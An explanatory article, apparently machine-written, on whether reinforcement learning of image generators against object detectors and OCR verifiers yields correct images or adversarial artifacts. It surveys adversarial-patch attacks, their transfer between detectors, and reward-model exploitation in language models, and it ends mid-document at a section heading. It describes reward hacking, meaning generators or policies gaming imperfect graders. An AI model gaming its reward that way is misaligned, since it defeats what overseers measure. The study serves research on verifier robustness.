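# Does reinforcement learning against perception models produce adversarial artifacts or correct images?

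## How perception models came to grade image generators

Text-to-image and text-to-video generators turn a written prompt into a picture or a clip. Since about 2023, researchers have also trained them by reinforcement learning. The generator makes many images, a second model scores each one, and training makes images like the high-scoring ones more likely. The second model is often a perception model, a network that analyses images, such as an object detector or a text reader. Using one is much cheaper than paying people to score every image. But perception models make mistakes, so a generator trained for high scores may learn either to draw what the prompt asks for or to make images that the perception model wrongly scores highly.

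*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a widely used open image generator, 32 times on the prompt "a photo of a dog right of a tie". On most attempts, the model drew a dog wearing a tie. A detector found both objects in 30 of the 32 images but the requested arrangement in none. After reinforcement learning against the same detector, a copy of the model passed 29 times out of 32. The sample pictures show a dog and a tie set apart on a plain background, so the score seems to be right in this case. The score alone could not have shown this, because it would be the same if the images contained a dog beside a smear of texture that the detector labels "tie".

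### The generator and its graders

A diffusion model starts from random noise and, at each step, uses a network to predict a slightly cleaner image, given the prompt. Flow models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, use a simpler method. In their original training, a program mixes a real image x₀ with noise x₁ in the proportion x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, and the network learns to predict the direction from the image to the noise, x₁ − x₀. This training doesn't check whether a generated image matches its prompt, for example whether the dog is on the right. To generate an image, the program starts at pure noise (t = 1) and follows the predicted direction backwards to t = 0. The same prompt and starting noise, or "seed", give the same image every time.

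The graders turn a picture into data. An object detector returns a list of objects, each with a class name, a rectangular box and a confidence between 0 and 1. An optical character recognition (OCR) model returns the text it finds. A depth estimator returns an estimated distance from the camera for every pixel. To use these outputs as a reward, somebody has to write a rule that converts them into a score.

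Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, wrote such rules for a benchmark of 553 prompts. Their detector covers 80 everyday object classes, and they keep detections above a confidence of 0.3, or 0.9 when the prompt asks for a count. For "right of", the rule compares the centres of the two boxes. Object B is to the right of object A only if

x_B > x_A + 0.1 (w_A + w_B),

where x is the horizontal position of a centre and w the width of a box. With a dog 300 pixels wide and a tie 50 pixels wide, the dog's centre has to lie more than 35 pixels to the right of the tie's. A tie that hangs from the dog's own neck will often miss that margin.

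Rendered text is simpler to grade. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the reward r = max(1 − N_e/N_ref, 0), where N_e is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the text in the image into the requested text, and N_ref is the length of the requested text. If the requested text is "OPEN" and the OCR model returns "OPEM", the reward is 0.75. A depth reward can compare estimated distances with a requested layout, or compare the geometry of consecutive video frames.

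Ghosh and colleagues intended their rules for measuring image generators, because human evaluation is expensive and the number of generators was growing fast. In the same year, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) showed in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* how to train a diffusion model on practically any score. They treated each denoising step as a decision and gave the reward once the image was complete. Their method needs only the score, not its gradient (how the score would change with each pixel). They tried scores based on compressed file size, predicted aesthetic ratings, and the similarity between the prompt and a vision-language model's description of the image.

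In 2025, Liu and colleagues used the GenEval checker as the reward for reinforcement learning, and the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 63% to 95%. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *BLIP3o-NEXT*, applied the same kind of reward to a generator that first produces an image as a sequence of 729 discrete tokens. They concluded that in reinforcement learning for images, designing the metric is harder than designing the algorithm.

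### The training loop

A verifier, in what follows, is a model or program that checks a generated image for a requested property and returns a score used as reward. Policy optimization means training the generator (the "policy") to make its high-scoring outputs more likely, using the scores but not the verifier's gradients. The version that Liu and colleagues adapted to flow models is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. One round goes like this:

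1. Take a prompt and generate a group of G images from different noise. Liu and colleagues used G = 24. They also add fresh noise at every denoising step, because a flow model is otherwise deterministic after the seed and has nothing to explore, and they cut the steps from 40 to 10 during training to save time.
2. Run the verifier on each image, which gives the rewards r₁ to r_G.
3. Compute the advantage of each image, A_i = (r_i − mean) / std, with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group.
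4. Adjust the generator's weights so that the denoising steps behind images with a positive advantage become more probable and the steps behind the others less probable. A clipping rule limits the size of the change.
5. Charge the generator a KL penalty, β·D_KL, for moving away from the model it started from. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.04 for the detector and text rewards.

Suppose one image in a group of four passes. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The passing image gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four images get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

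The formula uses only the image's score, so an image that fools the verifier gets the same +1.73 as a correct one. Sampling offers some protection, since a trick has to appear in some prompt's group before the update can reinforce it. But it doesn't have to appear for every prompt. Zhang and Liu argue that successes on some prompts can carry over to others on which the original model never succeeded, because all prompts share one set of weights. They were explaining how real skills spread, but it seems a trick could spread the same way.

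The KL penalty is a second restraint on training. In a flow model, it is proportional to the squared distance between the directions that the current and original networks predict from the same noisy image, so the model incurs a large penalty for drawing a picture that the original would almost never draw. Liu and colleagues found that the detector-trained model reached the same GenEval score with and without the penalty, but an automatic rating of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. However, because the penalty measures only distance from the original model, it discourages correct images that the original would not have drawn as well as nonsensical ones.

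### Scores, truth and false accepts

For a given prompt, let V(x) be the verifier's score for an image x. Let T(x) be 1 if the image really has the requested property, as a careful person would judge it, and 0 if it does not. Training pushes up V, while the people who run the training want T. The false accepts are the images with V high and T = 0: the verifier scores them as correct although the requested property is absent or malformed. Images with V low and T = 1 are false rejects. Over everything a generator produces for a prompt,

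share that passes = share truly correct − share falsely rejected + share falsely accepted.

A pass rate can rise because more images are correct, because the verifier now passes correct images it used to reject, or because it passes more incorrect ones. All three can happen in one run. Reward hacking usually means raising the reward without achieving what its designers meant it to measure, or at the expense of it. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, as optimizing an imperfect proxy in a way that worsens results on the true objective.

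These verifiers make errors even before a generator is trained against them. Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 human annotations on 1,200 images. The GenEval checker agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. The checker tended to be too strict. People accepted 72% of a sample of images from IF-XL, the best generator in the study, but the model's GenEval score was 61%.

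The strictness may have become worse with newer generators. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "benchmark drift" in which a fixed judge fails to keep up with the models it grades. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for steering generators towards a prompt's content, includes an audit of 227 images that the original GenEval checker had rejected. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. GPT-5.5 can also make mistakes, and because the audit covered only rejected images, it doesn't show how many incorrect images the checker accepted. But if the figure is even roughly right, a generator could gain many points by making correct content easier to detect.

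The 83% was measured on real photographs and on images from generators not trained against GenEval, and it does not carry over to generators trained against it. Training searches for images with high V, so if the generator can produce images that V wrongly accepts, it will produce more of them than would occur by chance.

### Adversarial examples

Research on adversarial examples gives good reason to expect many false accepts. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a network changes its output although a person sees no change. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) dropped the requirement that the change be invisible. An adversarial patch is a visible image region optimized to make a vision model give a wrong output. The researchers optimized theirs over many photographs at random positions, sizes and rotations, so that one printed sticker would work almost anywhere.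 A classifier labelled a photo of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the sticker was placed on the table, the classifier returned "toaster" with 99% confidence.

Brown and colleagues followed the classifier's gradients, but its scores alone can be enough to find images that fool it. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) used evolutionary algorithms, among other methods, to produce images that people cannot recognize but that classifiers assign to a familiar class with near-certainty. The algorithm judged each candidate by the network's output, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains. Reinforcement learning against a verifier also proposes images, scores them, and favours those that score well. However, it starts from a text-to-image model that already draws recognizable dogs and ties, correct images also earn high scores, and the KL penalty keeps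 the search near the pictures the model used to make. Whether the result is adversarial artifacts or correct images is an empirical question.

### Four outcomes

Training against a verifier can produce four kinds of high-scoring image, and one run may contain all of them.

- Correct content: the dog now stands to the right of the tie.
- Verifier-friendly simplification, which is correct content made plainer, larger or more isolated because the verifier reads it more easily: the dog and the tie stand apart on an empty background, in nearly the same layout on every seed.
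- Content that fits the verifier's own categories or reading habits but not the prompt: the prompt asks for a sign that says "OPEN", the sign says "REOPENING", and the text checker gives it full marks.
- Adversarial artifact, a false accept caused by a pattern that triggers the verifier but that a person would not take for the requested content: a blotch of stripes that the detector labels "tie".

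The sign is a made-up example, but it follows from a real rule. According to Zhang and Liu, the text reward released with Flow-GRPO ignores capitals and spaces and counts zero errors if the target occurs anywhere in the recognized text. GenEval's official rule has a similar gap. An image with three books and two laptops passes for the prompt "a photo of a book and a laptop". Malformed objects belong in the same category. Hong and colleagues saw distorted tennis rackets from models trained on each of the rewards they tried, including an object detector. A person would still call one of these a broken racket, but would not name the requested object at all when shown an adversarial artifact.

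A verifier's categories can also influence what a model draws without causing the verifier to accept a wrong image. When prompted for "a purple bear", Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium draws a purple toy, which the GenEval detector labels "teddy bear" and therefore marks as incorrect. Zhang and Liu found that a version trained without the KL penalty draws the animal instead and passes every time. The detector's list of classes determined which kind of bear the model drew, but the image does show a purple bear.

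Simplification is a side effect of training, not a false accept. The prompt asked for a dog and a tie and left the background open, so T(x) is still 1. Hong and colleagues report that models trained on a detector reward drew simpler, object-centred scenes with less diversity and realism, neither of which V measures. Someone who wanted varied pictures can fairly call that reward hacking, in the sense of a gain made at the expense of something else. But the detector was still right, and a second detector would probably give the same result. The verifier is wrong only in the last two outcomes in the list.

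### Two meanings of "verifiable reward"

Papers on image generation often call detector and OCR rewards "verifiable". Liu and colleagues use the word for GenEval and text-rendering rewards, as do Chen and colleagues, who contrast these with "model-based" rewards such as predictors of human preference. The term comes from training language models on mathematics and code, where a program compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests. The tests may omit cases, but the program does not misread its input, as an OCR model can when it mistakes a 7 for a 1.

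In most image work, only the final scoring rule is exact. The reward for counting, 1 − |N_gen − N_ref|/N_ref, is arithmetic, but N_gen, the number of objects in the picture, is a neural network's estimate. Hong and colleagues therefore class image rewards as imperfect proxies that are often not verifiable at all. For rewards based on detectors and text readers, this seems a better description than "verifiable". A detector-based reward is more specific than a preference score and easier to debug, but both depend on a model's output.

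Adding graders does not change this by itself. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encouraged garbled text that no prompt had requested. The remedy was another reward, in which Qwen3.6-27B, also a neural network, checks each image for such text. Some image rewards are mathematically exact and need no perception model, such as the file size that Black and colleagues used, or a program that checks some simple properties by reading pixel values directly.

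## Adversarial patches found from scores alone, and whether they fool other detectors

A generator trained with reinforcement learning gets only scores from its verifier. People who attack vision models often work under the same restriction. Security researchers call an attack black-box if it doesn't use the model's weights and gradients, and white-box if it does. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) surveys 20 black-box attacks and sorts most of them by the information they need. A score-based attack uses the model's confidence in each class. A decision-based attack uses only the final label. A transfer attack builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and then applies them to the target.

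Reinforcement learning against a verifier resembles a score-based attack, or a decision-based one if the verifier returns only pass or fail. Transfer between detectors also matters, because if an image that fools one detector rarely fools another, a second detector can reveal that the image is adversarial.

### Reinforcement learning against an image classifier

*PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) used reinforcement learning to fool classifiers that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. In the harder version of the task, the attack must make the classifier return a chosen wrong class, such as "leopard" for a photo with no leopard. The attack may only paste small square patches onto the photo.

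The patches come from a dictionary of textures. To build it, the researchers passed ImageNet photos through VGG19, an older classifier, and recorded which of its internal features tended to be active together. This statistic captures colours and markings but not their arrangement, so it preserves a leopard's spots but not the shape of its body. The researchers grouped these statistics into 30 clusters per class and synthesized one texture image from each cluster.

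The search is a small reinforcement learning problem:

- The state consists of the photo, the classifier and the choices made so far.
- The actions are five numbers per patch. Two give its position in the photo, one picks a texture of the target class, and two give the spot in that texture from which to cut the patch.
- The reward is ln y′, where y′ is the probability that the classifier gives to the target class. In the easier version, where any wrong answer will do, the reward is ln(1 − y), where y is the probability of the correct class.
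- The policy is a small recurrent network that outputs a probability for every possible choice.

The logarithmic reward guides the search long before the attack succeeds. If a patch raises the target's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the classifier's answer probably stays the same, but the reward rises from −6.9 to −4.6. Each agent learns to place one patch. If the attack still fails, a new agent learns to place another, up to a fixed limit.

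Yang and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 photos. The table shows the results of the targeted attack on ResNet50, a widely used classifier. A query is one run of the classifier. The textured attacks could place up to ten patches.

| Method | Photos classified as the target | Area covered | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, grey patches | 23.2% | 71.5% | 50,000 |
| Reinforcement learning, single-colour patches | 25.9% | 18.5% | 28,361 |
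| Reinforcement learning, textured patches of 2% each | 97.6% | 7.8% | 15,728 |
| Reinforcement learning, textured patches of 4% each | 99.7% | 10.0% | 8,643 |
| Reinforcement learning, textured patches of 10% each | 100% | 15.4% | 3,747 |
| Random search, textured patches of 4% each | 99.8% | 10.9% | 14,345 |

The attack did about as well on three other architectures. It also fooled a classifier trained on images with scrambled textures so that it would rely on shape. The success rate there was 100%, with 10.3% of the photo covered.

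Single-colour patches covering about 5% of the photo cut ResNet50's accuracy from 72.8% to zero, but they rarely made it predict a class the attacker had chosen. Yang and colleagues explain that a targeted attack has to add information, and a plain patch can only remove it. A generator rewarded for drawing a tie is like a targeted attack, because it also has to add information.

In the last row of the table, random search over the same textures succeeded as often as reinforcement learning but needed about 1.7 times as many queries. So the attack seems to work because classifiers respond strongly to texture, and the search method mostly affects how many queries it needs. The number of queries is small by the standards of generator training. With groups of 24 images, as in Flow-GRPO, 8,643 queries correspond to about 360 groups, although the attack uses them all on one photo.

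### Searching inside a generator's image space

Patches like these look out of place. A generator trained on real images might not produce them, because it has learned to make realistic pictures. *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023) provides evidence on this, though its attack makes detectors miss people rather than report objects that aren't there.

They used BigGAN, a pretrained generator that turns a list of 120 numbers, the latent vector, into a picture of an ImageNet class. Their attack never edits pixels. It changes only the latent vector z, using an evolution strategy:

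1. Draw n random vectors ε₁ to ε_n and generate a patch from each z + σε_i, where σ sets the size of the change.
2. Paste each patch onto the clothing of people in photographs, run the detector, and compute a loss L_i. The main part of the loss is the detector's confidence that a box holds an object, multiplied by its confidence that the object is a person.
3. Estimate the direction in which the loss rises as (1/nσ) Σ L_i ε_i, and move z the opposite way.

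The largest runs evaluated 110 patches in each of 1,000 rounds, for a total of 110,000 evaluations. The targets were three small versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors that predict all boxes in one pass; SSD, another one-pass detector; and DETR, which uses a transformer. The table gives average precision for detecting people, which summarizes a detector's performance over all confidence thresholds. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack, and each entry is the method's best result.

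| Detector | No patch | Random search over pixels | Evolution over pixels | Random search in BigGAN | Evolution in BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 77.7 | 68.2 | 23.2 |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0 | 79.6 | 77.9 | 67.1 | 16.3 |
| YOLOv5s | 94.0 | 73.6 | 71.8 | 53.5 | 28.6 |
| SSD | 72.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 61.9 | 37.2 |
| DETR | 95.4 | 88.7 | 87.7 | 87.0 | 57.3 |

Some of each drop comes from covering part of a person, and the pixel searches, which found little, give a rough idea of how much. Evolution inside BigGAN did far better than evolution over pixels with the same number of queries. A patch of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 adjustable values, too many for a search that uses only scores, while the search inside BigGAN adjusts only 120. So the generator's training on natural images made the attack easier. Reinforcement learning on a text-to-image model likewise searches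 among images the model can already produce, and some of those may fool a verifier.

Requiring realism weakened the attack. Among white-box attacks in the same comparison, one with no realism constraint cut the average precision of YOLOv5s to 25.6, while one that worked through a generator cut it only to 36.1. Lapid and colleagues also found that their patches tended to become abstract, unlike the images BigGAN normally produces. To prevent this, they rewarded patches for resembling a particular ImageNet class, as scored by a separate classifier, and limited each latent number to ±10. That limit is loose, since BigGAN's ordinary inputs come from a normal distribution and rarely go beyond ±3. Even so, 40 survey participants gave three of the finished patches an average naturalness of 72 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 60 and 15 for patches from two earlier methods.

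The abstract patches show the risk of relying on the generator alone to keep images realistic. Without a latent limit, the search moved to the edge of what BigGAN can produce. The KL penalty in generator training acts against this kind of drift, much as the latent limit did here. But a person in a shirt with a dog printed on it is close to what a text-to-image model would draw anyway, and such a shirt could still lower a detector's confidence in the person. Realism therefore seems to restrict the kinds of adversarial images a search can find, without ruling them out.

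Newer black-box searches also work on larger detectors. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports that its search suppressed the target's detection in 77.5% of cases on YOLOv5, 89.7% on Faster R-CNN and 59.1% on YOLOS, a transformer detector. Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector that first proposes regions that may hold an object and then classifies each one.

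### Hiding an object and inventing one

Most detector attacks hide something, usually a person or a stop sign. A generator rewarded for detections would instead need a pattern that makes the detector report an object that is not there. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, call the two types disappearance and creation attacks, while Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, call them hiding and appearing attacks. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) adds a third type, mislabelling, in which the detector finds a real object but gives it the wrong label, such as "umbrella" for a stop sign.

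Making a detector report an object that isn't there should, in principle, be easier than hiding a real one. A detector considers hundreds or thousands of overlapping candidate boxes for each object and keeps the most confident one. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that suppressing one box achieves nothing because the detector uses another, so the attack has to suppress all of them at once. An attack that invents an object needs only one box above the confidence threshold.

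The early results do not show this advantage. When Eykholt and colleagues covered a stop sign with a printed poster, YOLOv2 failed to detect it in 85.6% of video frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. For the creation attack, they optimized a sticker in two steps, first raising the detector's confidence that a box held any object to 0.2 and then raising the probability of "stop sign". With several printed copies on a cupboard and an office wall, YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They call these results preliminary because they had spent much less time on this attack, and they found it more sensitive to the sticker's size, its surroundings and camera movement.

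In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) studied invented objects more systematically. They made 60 patches, each meant to make one of three detectors report one of ten classes, including "apple", "cat", "laptop" and "person". They placed each patch in 15 ordinary photos at random positions and angles, covering 5% to 25% of the image. They counted a success when the detector reported an object at the patch with a confidence above 0.3, also GenEval's usual cut-off. Each table cell gives the share of cases in which the detector reported the intended class, followed in brackets by the share in which it reported any class.

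| Patch optimized on | Tested on Faster R-CNN | Tested on SSD | Tested on RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% (89%) | 4% (64%) | 37% (84%) |
| SSD | 8% (71%) | 23% (70%) | 7% (67%) |
| RetinaNet | 14% (72%) | 1% (62%) | 39% (78%) |

Patches produced the intended class between 23% and 50% of the time on the detector used to make them. Getting the detector to report any object at all was much easier, partly because shape alone could be enough. The detectors often labelled square patches "kite" and round ones "doughnut". A model rewarded for "a photo of a cat" gets no reward when the detector reports a kite, so the relevant figure is the first in each cell, the rate for the intended class.

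Braunegg and colleagues also printed the patches, and 20 volunteers photographed them in public places. The success rates on the detectors the patches were made for fell to 17%, 6% and 3%. In these photos, a patch covered only about 2% of the image, and the camera and viewing angle changed its appearance. A generator avoids these difficulties because its pixels go straight to the verifier and its patterns can be any size.

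Other attacks have also made detectors report objects that were not there. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018) added barely visible patterns to an image's background and obtained false detections of a chosen class there. In *DPatch* (2018), a patch as small as 40 by 40 pixels could make a detector report only the patch and none of the real objects in the image. Zhao and colleagues nested one pattern inside another so that the detector would respond to the inner one at close range and the outer one from a distance. Their best success rate across hiding and appearing attacks was 92.4%, at distances of 1 to 25 metres.

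Eykholt, Braunegg, Zhao and their colleagues used the detector's gradients to make it report objects that were not there. The attacks by Lapid and colleagues and the 2026 budget-aware search used only the detector's scores, but they hid real objects. The targeted attack by Yang and colleagues is therefore the closest match to a generator's situation, because it uses scores alone to add evidence for an absent class. However, it fools classifiers, which must always choose a class, whereas a detector can report nothing.

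A generator trained with a counting reward can also increase its reward by hiding objects from the detector. If the prompt asks for two bears and the image shows three, the generator gets the full reward if a pattern in the image hides the third bear.

### How well patches transfer between detectors

A patch that fools a classifier usually does little to a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) showed that stop signs built to defeat a sign classifier did not fool YOLO or Faster R-CNN. In *DPatch*, the "toaster" sticker of Brown and colleagues also failed to fool Faster R-CNN, partly because that detector classifies about 20,000 regions per image. Newer detectors respond similarly. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches made for classifiers lowered the accuracy of Faster R-CNN from 36.9 to 33.6 and that of YOLOv11 from 45.7 to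 41.5. Adding natural noise to the patched images lowered the scores further, to 20.9 and 25.5, but this is weak evidence of transfer because noise harms detectors by itself.

Patches made on a detector transfer better. Wu and colleagues trained patches to hide people and tested them on several detectors. They included a plain grey patch to measure the effect of covering part of the body. The table gives average precision for detecting people, so a lower number again means a stronger attack.

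| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Made on YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| Made on YOLOv3 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 31.5 |
| Made on Faster R-CNN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 23.5 |
| Made on YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN together | 17.5 | 39.0 | 23.2 |

The patch made on YOLOv2 hid people from YOLOv3 almost as well as YOLOv3's own patch did, and it worked slightly better against Faster R-CNN than Faster R-CNN's own. Patches made on those two detectors transferred less well to YOLOv2. The grey patch accounts for a good part of the drop in detection, especially on Faster R-CNN, but far from all of it. The printed YOLOv2 patch performed poorly when held upside down, which suggests that the effect depends on the specific pattern and not just on a busy texture.

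Eykholt and colleagues also found that attacks made against YOLOv2 transferred to Faster R-CNN. The poster hid the stop sign in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors, and the stickers hid it in 58.9% and 18.9%. Their Faster R-CNN kept only detections above 80% confidence, while the default for YOLOv2 is 25%. A high threshold makes it easier to hide an object, because the attack doesn't have to lower the confidence as far, but harder to make the detector report one that isn't there.

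Recent studies agree on how well patches transfer between YOLO models, but not on how well they transfer from YOLO to other detectors. In *AdvSerial* (2026), which attacks pedestrian detectors on roadside cameras, a patch made on YOLOv5 succeeded on YOLOv2 87% of the time, but patches made on YOLO models succeeded on Faster R-CNN only 4% to 30% of the time. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN in both directions. The two attacks use different methods, so their results need not match, and it seems unsafe to quote a single transfer rate between YOLO and Faster R-CNN.

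Patches transfer better from transformer detectors to YOLO than from YOLO to transformer detectors. In *AdvSerial*, patches made on YOLO models fooled Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, in 16% to 62% of cases, while patches made on Deformable DETR fooled YOLO models about 74% of the time. Lapid and colleagues measured the same asymmetry. Patches made on the three YOLO versions left DETR with an average precision of 77 to 80, whereas the patch made on DETR lowered all three YOLO versions to about 45. That patch lowered DETR itself only to 57, so part of the asymmetry is that DETR is harder to fool. However, *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that its patches remained effective on RT-DETR2, a recent transformer detector, as well as on YOLOv8 and YOLO11.

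These figures are all for patches that hide real objects. The APRICOT results in the table above are more relevant to patches that make a detector report an object that isn't there. Patches made on Faster R-CNN produced the intended class 50% of the time on Faster R-CNN itself, 37% of the time on RetinaNet, and only 4% of the time on SSD. In the remaining four pairings, the rate was between 1% and 14%. A specific false object should transfer less well than a hidden real one, because anything that disturbs the detector can help to hide a person, but a false cat appears only if the second detector makes the same mistake as the first.

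This is encouraging for using a held-out verifier to check a trained generator, although the 37% figure shows when the check may fail.

### Why some detectors share their mistakes

In the APRICOT experiment, a shared feature extractor seems to have mattered more for transfer than a shared detection method. RetinaNet is a one-pass detector, like SSD and unlike Faster R-CNN. But RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN both extract features with ResNet-50, whereas the SSD model used a smaller network, MobileNet. All three were trained on COCO, a standard collection of photographs with labelled everyday objects, so shared training data was evidently not enough for strong transfer to SSD. With only three detectors, this evidence is only suggestive.

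The usual explanation for why a patch can fool other detectors is that two networks trained on the same photographs with the same labels learn many of the same useful cues. Spots, for instance, are good evidence of a leopard in real photos, so a pattern with spots but no leopard can mislead both networks. If a pattern instead exploits an accident of one network's weights, there is no reason to expect it to affect the other.

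Yang and colleagues used gradients to make ordinary adversarial patches against VGG19. With these patches added, VGG19 classified 98.2% of photos as the chosen class. Four other classifiers did so for at most 1.7%. The texture dictionary also came from VGG19, but its textures worked on all four. The textures had an advantage, because the search could choose among them using each classifier's own scores. Still, it could hardly have chosen well if the four classifiers had not responded to the textures at all.

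Wu and colleagues retrained their detectors from scratch to test whether a patch depends on a detector's exact weights. The patch made on the original YOLOv2 cut the retrained copy's average precision from 62.7 to 7.5, even lower than on the original. A retrained copy would therefore be a poor check on the original detector, since the same patch can fool both. The patches also worked on detectors trained on a different dataset.

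*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) repeatedly hardens a detector against patches, makes new patches for the hardened detector, and tests them on 21 ordinary YOLO models. Under some training schedules, patches from later rounds worked less well on the ordinary models, although second-round patches were sometimes stronger than first-round ones. The paper suggests that less hardened detectors have internal activations more similar to those of ordinary detectors, which would fit the explanation above.

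An attacker who wants transfer can optimize against several detectors at once. Wu and colleagues did this by adding up the losses:

L(P) = L₁(P) + L₂(P) + … + L_k(P),

where P is the patch and L_j measures how strongly detector j still finds the person. A change that exploits a quirk of one detector lowers only one term and may raise others. A change that exploits a cue common to all of them lowers every term, so the optimization favours it. The resulting patch should work better on a detector outside the group.

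The evidence for this is mixed. In the table, the patch made on YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN together was only slightly better against YOLOv3 than the one made on Faster R-CNN alone, and much worse than the one made on YOLOv2 alone, so the choice of model to attack can evidently matter as much as the number of models. On other photo collections, however, the ensemble patches were the strongest that Wu and colleagues tested, including against detectors trained on different data.

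Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, attacked face recognition systems without using the systems' gradients. They computed the patch's pattern from the gradients of several substitute models. A reinforcement learning agent used the target's scores to choose the patch's position, the step size and the weight of each substitute. In the best case, the attack succeeded 96.65% of the time with an average of 11 queries. Wei and colleagues explain that, with suitable weights, the combined substitutes imitate the target closely enough for their gradients to be useful.

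The same reasoning applies to a reward that combines several verifiers. A trick that fools only one of them gets a lower reward than it would from that verifier alone, which should reduce false accepts. But the tricks that still get a high reward are those that fool most of the group, and these are also the most likely to fool an additional verifier of the same kind.

### Transfer between language reward models

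There is a related result from language models, and it comes from training a policy instead of optimizing a patch. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers as a stand-in for human judgement. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write bad answers that a reward model scores highly. The trained model earned

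R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y)

for answer y to prompt x, where R₁ is the reward model under attack and R₂ a second reward model. The formula applied only if R₁ scored the answer above what an ordinary model's answers to that prompt usually get, and other answers earned much less. With λ between 8 and 12, the best strategy is to write answers that R₁ likes and R₂ strongly dislikes.

The method found a different weakness in each target. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward to answers without punctuation. In 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively, human judges preferred an ordinary answer to the one that the reward model had scored higher.

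These answers rarely fooled the other reward models. Bukharin and colleagues found weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. The method partly guarantees this, because the attack on the 340B model used the 70B model as R₂, so training penalized any answer that the 70B model scored highly. The attack on the 70B model is more convincing evidence, because it used a different, in-house model as R₂ and its answers still did not fool the 340B model. This result fits the low rates for invented objects in APRICOT, though the attack still selected for answers on which reward models disagree.

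### Where the comparison with generator training breaks down

The attacks in this section are designed to fool perception models. Yang and colleagues' agent receives a photo with no leopard in it and cannot draw one, so it can earn reward only through a false accept. A text-to-image generator can draw the leopard, and if that is easier than producing deceptive textures, training will mostly reinforce correct images. The attacks show that deceptive images exist and that scores are enough to find them, but not how often a search finds them when correct images earn the same reward.

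They also optimize for one photo or one target class at a time. Yang and colleagues train new agents for every photo and discard them afterwards. A generator keeps learning from other prompts, so a trick that works in one image has little lasting effect unless it also helps in others. The patches from Lapid, Wu and Braunegg's groups are closer to this situation, since one patch has to work on many photos. But each patch still concerns a single target class, and the attacker chooses exactly where to paste the finished patch. A generator would have to learn to draw the pattern itself, from varying noise and for varying prompts, despite the KL penalty.

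The reward also differs. Most of these searches use a continuous score, so they can improve a patch in small steps before it succeeds, which a pass/fail reward doesn't allow. Some black-box attacks use only the model's final label, and according to Mahmood and Rathbun, one of them needs 500 queries or fewer. But these attacks typically start with an image the model already gets wrong and then make it look more like the original, and a generator doesn't start with that advantage.

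Bukharin and colleagues tested, for language, how much it matters whether a policy is trained to fool a reward model or only to maximize its score. They compared their adversarial policy with an ordinary one, which they trained for three times as many steps as gave the best results. In a synthetic setting, a stronger reward model stood in for human judgement. An attack was a strict success if the target model scored an answer above average while the stronger model placed it among the very worst. The adversarial policy met this standard on every test prompt and the ordinary policy on 1.3% of them. The ordinary policy's answers were often still good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. On the three large reward models, human judges found that 18% to 24% of the ordinary policy's answers were worse than an alternative that the reward model had scored lower.

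## Training through the verifier's gradient compared with training on its scores

Many of the perception models used as verifiers have public weights, so the people who train a generator can often compute the verifier's gradient instead of relying on its scores. Following the gradient resembles a white-box attack, and training on scores resembles a black-box one. Attackers make adversarial examples by following a network's gradient, so it is plausible that a generator trained without the gradient would produce fewer of them, but the experiments support only part of this argument.

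### Backpropagating a reward through the generator

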